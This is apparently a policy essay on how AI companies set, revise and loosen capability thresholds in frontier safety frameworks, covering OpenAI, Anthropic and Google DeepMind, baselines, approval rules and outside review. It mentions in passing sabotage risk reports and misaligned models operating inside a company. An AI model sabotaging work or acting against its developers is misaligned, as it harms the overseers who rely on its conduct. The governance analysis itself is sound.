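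Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI says that, to meet the code, it also reports on each model and updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

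Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exemption leaves a gap, because attackers can improve or an open-weight rival can appear while the model's abilities stay the same. OpenAI's broader promise covers such changes in principle, but it works only if someone notices them. Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring risk factors outside their own models.

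For each model, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk might no longer hold. The hypothetical developer uses such conditions to trigger an early review.

| Event | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Staged break-ins set off a statistical alarm | Adds a control group and re-fits within 60 days |
| A new model solves more than 90% of the tasks | Treats the score as a lower limit and starts on a harder test |
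| Better tools add 0.3 or more to an old model's score | Retests every model still on sale |
| An open-weight model comes within 0.5 of the developer's best | Re-estimates how many gangs have access |
| An incident fits none of the scenarios | Adds the missing route within 30 days |

### Rules written before the results

The developer should decide in advance what it will do with each possible result, including one that makes the test useless. Anthropic faced such a result in February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores.

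Anthropic then ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. In one test, an experimental set-up more than doubled the model's performance.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The threshold requires sustained work, which short tasks can't test, and the company acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard required above the threshold, so that less depended on a subjective classification.

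Still, a yes-or-no survey is a poor substitute for a cut-off. If all 16 people thought there was a 20% chance that the model was over the threshold, all 16 would answer no, even though the hypothetical developer adds safeguards at a 10% chance. If the company asked each person for a probability before anyone saw the others' answers, it would have a number to compare with its limit.

The same month, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its thresholds. The new version relies heavily on Risk Reports, which assess the evidence more broadly than a set of cut-offs can. It also removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike some other companies, published extensive reasons for its changes. Readers can dispute those reasons, but they also need to know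 which models the old rules would have stopped and the new ones wouldn't.

On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation, which are both good reasons to doubt that it measures real persuasion. But a high score on a saturated test isn't evidence of low ability. If clearly harmless models also reach the range, the range is too low, and Anthropic should correct it for every model at once.

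The hypothetical developer's written rule is that if a model scores above the trigger point on a test that later turns out to be saturated or faulty, the model keeps its safeguards until a better test clears it. The developer may drop a test without following this requirement only if it finds the fault before testing the model.

OpenAI, for example, classified its Astra model under a rule written well in advance. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its capability thresholds, dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the framework's Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, after more tests, it placed Astra at that level under the same framework.

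### Running the old and new mappings together

Before the developer retires a mapping, it should test the old and new versions on results that neither was fitted to. Suppose the original mapping predicts that attackers using a model at C = 1 have a 35% chance of success, and the re-fitted one predicts 48%. If the next 100 staged attempts with such a model produce 46 successes, that result is about ten times as likely under the new mapping. A re-fit that only fit chance variation in the old data would probably do worse on this test.

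The developer should also classify all its earlier models under both the old and new mappings. It has to explain any case where it would have released a model under the new mapping that it held back under the old one. While both mappings are in use, the stricter classification applies, so nobody gains from introducing a lenient mapping just before a release.

### Who approves a change

The developer sets different approval rules for different changes.

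| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A re-fit that lowers the cut-off | The head of risk | At once, for up to 90 days, until a full review |
| A re-fit that raises the cut-off | A board committee, after an outsider has rerun the analysis | 30 days after publication |
| A new test version or new tools | The analysts, if no model changes class | After a period alongside the old version |
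| A different limit on harm | The full board | Only for models whose testing starts after publication |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and several executives may propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them. It has no separate procedure for changes that loosen the framework. Within those 30 days, it could also release a model under new rules before outsiders have read them.

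At Anthropic, several teams wrote the assessment of Opus 4.6 and another team criticised it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved changes to the text. However, a rule that covers only the text may miss changes to the mapping that leave the text as it was, for example when a company relies on a staff survey once a model reaches the benchmark limits.

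Most companies have even less separation between the people who assess risk and those who want to release the product. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies no points for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. A company can also change its staffing without changing its rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

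### Should it be easier to tighten than to loosen?

The developer's approval rules make tightening easier than loosening. One objection is that this builds in bias, just as the one-sided trials did. If the developer accepts every lower cut-off and rejects every higher one, after three trials it is using the lowest of four estimates, which on average is 0.41 too low. Its customers would face needless restrictions, and its estimates of risk would become less accurate each year.

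The developer would also be counting the same caution twice. Its safety margin of 0.48 already reflects the judgement that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless trigger. Adding 0.41 brings the effective margin to 0.89, which is about what it would choose if a miss were 100 times as bad. If the board believes a miss is that bad, it should say so and change the ratio.

A better reason to make loosening harder is that a company can usually remove needless safeguards later, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The company also has a financial interest in finding evidence for looser rules. If a study has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a higher cut-off, and the company runs four studies in private, there is a 19% chance that at least one will support it, and the company could publish only that one.

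A temporary tightening should probably require less evidence than a permanent change, which should require the same evidence in either direction. An alarm lowers the developer's cut-off at once, and the developer then has 90 days to run a full trial. After the trial, it sets the cut-off using the best estimate from all the data, whether that is higher or lower. The developer registers every trial before it starts so that it can't hide inconvenient results. The temporary cut-off has an expiry date because staff may hesitate to raise an alarm if they expect the restrictions to last forever.

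### Revisions to company frameworks

A vague threshold makes all these controls less useful, because a company can loosen it without changing its wording. If a framework promises safeguards when a model gives "meaningful uplift", this year's assessors may consider 10 percentage points meaningful, while next year's may require 20.

In a rating for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators, meaning that they barely mention such thresholds or omit them. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains this for several months.

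These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. SaferAI also favours the quantitative methods that the rating rewards, and it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anyone can easily check that the frameworks lack numbers, though. California's law may even encourage companies to leave numbers out, since the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate.

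When Google DeepMind revised its framework from version 2.0 to 3.0, it replaced some numbers with words. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two hacking thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one, and replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety arguments through further testing, but now says it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes can reflect learning or leave internal practice unaffected, but outsiders have no change log with reasons to help them judge.

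A company can also stop tracking an entire kind of harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that the problem partly needs a response from society but did not think this excused the company. He pointed out that the first version's highest level covered content able to convince almost anyone to act. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new version clearly better overall, especially in covering misaligned models inside the company, but too vague to be much of a commitment. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework includes harmful manipulation again, but without defined levels.

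After the Hugging Face breach and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework again. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework for OpenAI's new practices was still in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework yet. When it does, an auditor can start by checking whether Astra would still be at the Critical level under it.

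### Fixed and moving baselines

The choice of baseline can loosen a mapping more than any change in the cut-off. Suppose attackers succeed 25% of the time with 2021 tools, and competing companies then release five models, each slightly more helpful than the last.

| Model | Attackers' success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 5 points | 5 points |
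| Second | 35% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 40% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth | 45% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 5 points | 25 points |

If a company allows up to 15 points of uplift over the tools of 2021, the fourth model exceeds the limit. If it instead compares each model with the latest rival, every model passes, although attackers' success rate has doubled. No single company caused most of that increase.

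OpenAI's governance framework keeps the company's 2021 baseline for biology, but its hacking tiers have no baseline date. Tier 2 for hacking refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" for attackers, and fewer bottlenecks will remain as each new tool spreads.

Several companies also allow themselves to compare their models with rivals' models. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, which version 2.0 did not. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without those safeguards.

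The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a similar clause at OpenAI, which applies only if overall risk does not increase. That condition also depends on the baseline, because overall risk is already higher once a rival has released a dangerous model. OpenAI could then weaken its own safeguards and still claim to have added very little risk.

A company should publish comparisons with both the fixed and the moving baseline, and use the fixed one for its threshold. The moving baseline is useful for judging the effect of one release. If people can already download a model that gives attackers a 45% success rate, withholding one that gives them 50% prevents at most a five-point increase. But a small increase doesn't justify calling the total risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company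 at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If a company releases a model above its threshold because of a rival, it should describe the release as an exception.

Because few people still work with the tools of 2021, a developer might instead compare each model with the previous one and add up the gains. With 100 attempts in each group, the standard error in log-odds would be about 0.66 for the sum of the five comparisons in the table, but 0.31 for a direct comparison between the fifth model and the 2021 tools. The developer should therefore repeat the direct comparison every few releases, with volunteers who agree to work without AI.

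### Outside review and the public record

Outside reviewers can check whether a company followed its own rules, if they can see enough and publish what they find. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

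Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are fairly good, since readers will at least know that something is missing. However, the first assessments cover models' behaviour and safeguards during training and internal use. Auditors of a mapping would also need the raw test results, the discarded versions of the cut-off and the dates on which staff saw each result.

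Reviewers also need to be able to calculate the score themselves. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could adjust as confidence in safety methods grows. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company could loosen an adjustable limit or a private measurement without detection. An independent body could prevent this by running the calculation itself on texts that the companies have never seen.

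Public change records can be simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists corrections made the day after publication, such as removing a quotation attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar dated list. These lists save readers a lot of work. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covers mainly what has changed, because system cards are now frequent and the latest is more than 200 pages long. A mapping needs a similar list of changes to its rules, including how each change affects actual models.

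If the hypothetical developer's board decides to adopt the uplift limit, the public entry would look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Limit of 40% on attackers' success rate replaced by a limit of 15 points of uplift |
| Kind of change | Policy, with no new evidence about attackers |
| What the board knew | All the trial results, and that a model scoring 0.5 was awaiting release |
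| Trigger point | Rises from −0.09 to 0.76 |
| Earlier models that change class | None of those scoring 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 |
| Waiting models that change class | The one scoring 0.5 |
| Approval | Full board, with the outside reviewer's comments attached |
| Start | Models whose testing begins after publication, with no retests of older ones |

The small model therefore goes on sale with safeguards, even if the board was right to change the limit.
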